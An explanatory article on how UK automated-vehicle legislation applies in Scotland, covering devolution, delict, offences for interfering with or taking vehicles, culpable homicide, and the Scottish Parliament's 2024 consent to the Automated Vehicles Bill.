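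To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The 2018 Act did not define "safely". The Law Commissions considered the level of acceptable risk a political question and recommended that the Secretary of State publish a standard. The 2024 Act therefore requires the minister to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

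The insurance part of the 2018 Act came into force in April 2021, but the new system was still incomplete in late 2026. That year the government consulted on a draft of the Statement, which covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and protecting vulnerable road users. Ministers are to judge vehicles against the Statement, so full authorisation could hardly begin until it was final. In September ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but called for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The Law Commissions had warned in 2022 that any standard would have to be measurable and that this would not be easy.

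## Why Scots law needed its own analysis

Scotland has its own courts, criminal law and law of civil wrongs (called delict, the counterpart of English tort), separate from the legal system that England and Wales share. The Scotland Act 1998 also divides the power to change Scots law between the UK and Scottish Parliaments. Schedule 5 reserves the subject matter of the Road Traffic Act 1988 and the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 to the UK Parliament, with exceptions such as parking and the offence of disobeying road signs. The Scottish Parliament can legislate on delict and on crimes outside the road traffic legislation, including their penalties, procedure and evidence.

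A single crash could involve both reserved and devolved law. If a self-driving car broke the speed limit on a motorway near Glasgow and killed someone, the offence of causing death by dangerous driving would be reserved, but the motorway speed limit and culpable homicide, the Scottish crime closest to manslaughter, would be devolved. Compulsory motor insurance is reserved, but a negligence claim against the manufacturer would fall under the Scots law of delict.

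### One statute from Westminster

In the first consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission assumed that the UK Parliament would pass any new legislation. They did not argue for this assumption there, but the reason for it is fairly clear. The scheme depended on traffic offences, insurance and vehicle standards, which were largely reserved to the UK Parliament, so the Scottish Parliament could not have enacted its main parts. The UK Parliament could enact all of it, because it could still make law for Scotland on devolved matters.

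Under the Sewel Convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. Section 28(8) of the Scotland Act records the convention, but the courts do not enforce it. UK government guidance also calls for consent when a bill changes the powers of the Scottish Parliament or the Scottish Ministers.

By 2022 the Law Commissions wanted the user-in-charge to be immune from prosecution for the way the car drove, but some of the offences concerned were devolved. The Scottish Parliament's *Report on the Legislative Consent Memorandum and Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the public would not understand "different or partial immunities" based on which offences were devolved. The Commissions wanted the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments to work together on a uniform scheme for Great Britain.

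### Delict and the 2018 Act

The 2018 Act makes the difference between tort and delict less important for an injured person, because the claim against the insurer is made under a statute that applies in both jurisdictions. The difference still matters when the insurer tries to recover its money, because it can claim only from someone who was liable to the victim, and in Scotland a careless manufacturer's liability depends on the law of delict. Where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 did not cover the loss, as with commercial property, the insurer would have to show in delict that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage.

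The result under Scots law would usually be the same as under English law. The leading case on manufacturers' negligence, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), was a Scottish appeal, and English courts have followed it ever since.

Parliament still had to fit a new kind of liability into two sets of older statutes. It set time limits for claims by adding parallel sections to the Limitation Act 1980 for England and Wales and to the Prescription and Limitation (Scotland) Act 1973. The limits are the same in both jurisdictions, and the three years an injured person has to claim can run from the date they knew they might have a claim rather than from the accident.

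Claims over deaths needed a similar adjustment. The Fatal Accidents Act 1976 and its Scottish counterpart, the Damages (Scotland) Act 2011, let relatives claim from a person whose conduct caused the death. An insurer does not cause the death, so section 6 of the 2018 Act treats it as if it had. The sums may differ, because England and Wales have a fixed award for bereavement while Scottish courts assess the loss of each close relative.

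The Law Commissions also noted, in a footnote, that Scottish courts cannot award punitive damages for negligence, whereas English courts can in principle. This mattered little in practice, because no court in England and Wales had yet awarded such damages in a case about manufacturers' liability.

They also found it unsettled whether a court can reduce a victim's compensation to nothing for contributory negligence. English judges had disagreed. In Scotland, J. Thomson argued in the textbook *Delictual Liability* that a person who is solely to blame does not "share" responsibility, so the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 cannot apply. But in *McEwan v Lothian Buses* (2006) the judge, Lord Emslie, saw no logical reason to rule out a 100% reduction.

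Scottish and English courts might also disagree about when an automated vehicle has "caused" an accident. The Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, accepted this possibility in its February 2019 response. It thought that separate case law would properly reflect two legal systems, and expected judges in each to find the other's reasoning persuasive. Insurers who price policies for the whole of Great Britain might have been more concerned, but the UK Supreme Court hears civil appeals from both jurisdictions and could settle a conflict.

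### Interfering with vehicles and signs

The criminal law differed more. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road, or interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The offence applies only where a reasonable person would see an obvious danger of injury or serious damage to property. The Law Commissions thought it would cover someone who blocked a car's sensor or shone a laser pointer at its lidar, if this was obviously dangerous.

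Section 22A does not apply in Scotland. The nearest Scottish offence, in section 100 of the Roads (Scotland) Act 1984, is a list of particular acts:

- leaving something on a road so that it damages the road
- painting, writing or fixing a mark on a road, a traffic sign or certain roadside objects
- lighting a fire within 30 metres of a road, or letting one spread there, so that it damages the road or endangers traffic.

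Someone who paints over a stop sign therefore commits the offence, but someone who turns the sign to face the wrong way does not, although either act could send a car through a junction without stopping. Section 100 does not cover interference with vehicles either. The Law Commissions observed that this second omission might matter less than it seemed, because section 25 of the 1988 Act does apply in Scotland and prohibits tampering with a vehicle's brakes or any "other part of its mechanism". They thought sensors were part of the mechanism but asked whether this should be made explicit in the legislation. The Law Society of Scotland thought the clarification was unnecessary.

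Other Scottish offences covered some of the remaining acts. A person who damages a car can be guilty of vandalism or of malicious mischief, an older common law crime, and section 129 of the 1984 Act makes it an offence to place something on a road so as to obstruct or endanger road users. That left a fairly small group of dangerous acts that no offence covered, of which moving a sign is the best example.

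The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether to extend section 22A to Scotland. The Law Society of Scotland thought this "advisable", although it generally opposed duplicating existing offences. Cycling Scotland wanted a Scottish equivalent of the section, and asked that any framework recognise the differences in Scots law and the devolution of the rules on traffic signs. These answers suggest two routes. The UK Parliament could extend its own offence, probably without needing consent because road traffic offences are largely reserved, or the Scottish Parliament could widen section 100. The Commissions returned to interference in their third consultation, which included a chapter on possible new offences.

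### Taking vehicles

Scots law on taking a vehicle without permission was broader than English law. The English offence, in section 12 of the Theft Act 1968, applies to a "conveyance", which must be built to carry people and cannot be a vehicle that is controllable only from outside. It therefore excludes driverless delivery vehicles and passenger vehicles with no controls inside. The Law Commissions gave the example of a group of people who pick up a pizza delivery vehicle and put it on top of a bus shelter, which they thought would not be a crime under English law as it stood.

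The Scottish offence, in section 178 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, applies to any "motor vehicle", so the Law Commissions concluded that it would cover all automated vehicles. They asked whether to widen the English offence to match. The Law Society of Scotland had no comment on this question, which concerned English law.

But the Scottish offence is wider only in the vehicles it covers. The offender must take the vehicle and "drive" it away, but the people in the pizza example only lifted theirs. It is also unclear whether someone who got into another person's self-driving car and told it to leave would have driven it away, especially as the Law Commissions were proposing that the user of such a car should not count as its driver. They did not discuss this in the chapter. Ordinary theft might cover both cases in Scotland, where, unlike in England, the prosecution need not prove that the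 thief meant to keep the property permanently.

### Deaths on the road

When a driver kills someone, prosecutors in Scotland and in England and Wales normally rely on offences in the Road Traffic Act, such as causing death by dangerous driving. If the car was driving itself, there may be no driver to charge, and the older common law crimes of culpable homicide in Scotland and manslaughter in England and Wales become more important. A supplementary report on cycling safety for the UK Government described culpable homicide as "similar to but not the same as manslaughter". In a background paper to the first consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also found considerable similarities between the two crimes.

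English law has two relevant kinds of manslaughter. A person commits unlawful act manslaughter by causing death through a crime that any reasonable person would recognise as dangerous, such as punching someone. The crime must involve more than negligence, so dangerous driving does not count. For gross negligence manslaughter, a breach of a duty of care must have caused the death, the risk of death must have been obvious and serious at the time, and a jury must consider the conduct "truly exceptionally bad".

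Culpable homicide covers blameworthy killing that falls short of murder, and its boundaries are less exact. In one form, the accused was committing another crime, usually assault, when the victim died. In another, the accused was doing something lawful recklessly. Scottish judges once treated any fault as enough, but in *Drever and Tyre* (1885), a case about a collision between ships, the judge told the jury that a slight fault would not make someone a criminal. By 1931 the prosecution had to prove "gross and palpable carelessness", and a later court spoke of criminal indifference to the consequences. Prosecutors still use the charge for some road deaths. In *Purcell* (2007), a driver who killed a young boy by driving recklessly was charged with murder and convicted of culpable homicide.

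The Law Commissions expected automated vehicles to raise the same obstacle in both systems. Either crime could apply to a developer whose negligence was bad enough, but so many people contribute to a driving system that it would be hard to blame one of them. Prosecutors would be more likely to charge the company. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 covers both systems, with one offence that has an English name and a Scottish one. The prosecution must show that failings by senior managers were a substantial part of a gross breach of duty. The first ten years brought 25 convictions, mostly of small or medium-sized companies.

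The Scottish analysis mattered more when someone outside the company caused the death. In the English case *R v Meeking* (2012), a passenger pulled the handbrake during an argument with her husband, who was driving, and he died in the crash. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction for unlawful act manslaughter, the unlawful act being an offence under section 22A. The criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth objected that this offence is essentially a crime of negligence, which should not be enough for unlawful act manslaughter. Because of this doubt, the Law Commissions asked whether there should be a new offence of causing death or serious injury by such interference where an automated vehicle was involved.

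The Law Society of Scotland replied that Scots law did not need one. Scottish courts had already accepted that a death following a breach of a statute could be culpable homicide if the accused was reckless, so Ashworth's objection did not necessarily apply. If the accused was not reckless, the Society did not see why they should carry the stigma of a homicide conviction. This is a good answer on deaths, but it leaves out serious injuries, which the question also covered and to which culpable homicide cannot apply.

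### Procedure

Scotland also prosecutes crime differently. The Lord Advocate heads the prosecution service, and the essential facts of a case normally need corroboration, meaning evidence from more than one source. A sheriff may hold a fatal accident inquiry into the kind of death that a coroner would investigate in England. The Law Commissions used none of these differences in their chapter on interference or their comparison of the homicide offences, though they look like obvious reasons for a separate Scottish analysis. The corroboration rule could matter if the main evidence that a car was driving itself came from the car's own data, but this is an inference from the rule, not an argument the Commissions made there.

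They did point to the discretion of Scottish prosecutors, who can choose between charges of murder and culpable homicide and can accept a guilty plea to the lesser crime. They also noted "slight differences" in how English and Scottish judges define driving. These differences could affect even the reserved offences, because the same word in the Road Traffic Act might lead to different results on either side of the border.

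### What Scotland agreed to in 2024

The UK government introduced the Automated Vehicles Bill in November 2023 and accepted that clause 40 and Part 5 needed the Scottish Parliament's consent. Clause 40 would let the Secretary of State require the Scottish Ministers and others to report incidents. Part 5 would create permits for automated passenger services, and taxi licensing is devolved. In Scotland, the Scottish Ministers would issue permits for services like taxis, with the agreement of the local licensing authorities, while the Secretary of State would deal with services like buses.

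The two governments disagreed about clauses 46 to 51, on the user-in-charge. The UK government considered them reserved because they concerned the use of vehicles on roads, part of the subject matter of the 1988 Act. It thought any effect on devolved offences was incidental. The Scottish Government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2023) rejected this view but made no recommendation, because there had been "no meaningful engagement" on the details before the bill appeared.

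Two months later, the Scottish Government's *Supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2024) gave a fuller argument. The Scottish Government read the reservation as covering minimum standards for the safe use of vehicles, rather than every rule about using them. It also argued that changes to devolved offences could not be incidental when the clauses were meant to remove or clarify liability for offences. It still recommended consent to all the disputed clauses except clause 50. It was content with the immunity itself because the policy followed the joint review, which it called "extensive" and "expert led".

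Clause 50 would let the Secretary of State make regulations to change or clarify how traffic legislation applies to a user-in-charge. The regulations could amend Acts of the Scottish Parliament, and the Secretary of State would not have to consult the Scottish Government or Parliament. Scottish ministers and officials told a committee that the power could affect the rules on bus lanes, parking and low emission zones. It might, for example, lead to different fines for automated and ordinary cars in bus lanes.

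The UK minister, Anthony Browne, answered that the law had to keep up with the technology, since it might become right to shift more responsibility away from the user. He expected the power to affect mainly reserved offences. The Law Commissions had recommended a power to clarify how existing law applied to the user-in-charge. The Scottish Government did not object to that in principle and agreed that the rules should be consistent across Great Britain, but it wanted a duty to seek consent, or at least to consult.

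The Scottish Government had the better argument on whether the effects were incidental, because the purpose of an immunity is to remove liability and the Law Commissions had acknowledged in 2022 that some of this immunity concerned devolved offences. Whether the clause was legally a matter for Westminster or the Scottish Parliament is a separate question, which the Scottish Parliament's transport committee declined to decide. It was disappointed that the governments had failed to agree when their policy differences seemed "relatively minor". The Welsh Government had not claimed that these clauses needed its consent, since criminal justice is not devolved in Wales.

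On 16 April 2024 the Scottish Parliament consented to the relevant provisions except clause 50. The Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) record no division on the motion. Two weeks later the Scottish National Party MP Gavin Newlands proposed two amendments in the House of Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords]* (2024). One would have required the devolved parliaments' consent before a minister used the power in devolved areas, and the other only consultation. Newlands argued that a minister's promises could not bind a successor, and that a general election was likely within months. He also pointed out that Scotland already had its own speed limits and drink-driving law, so the rules could not be completely uniform anyway. Closing for his party that day, he said he would watch that ministers kept their commitments on clause 50. The bill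 became law on 20 May 2024.
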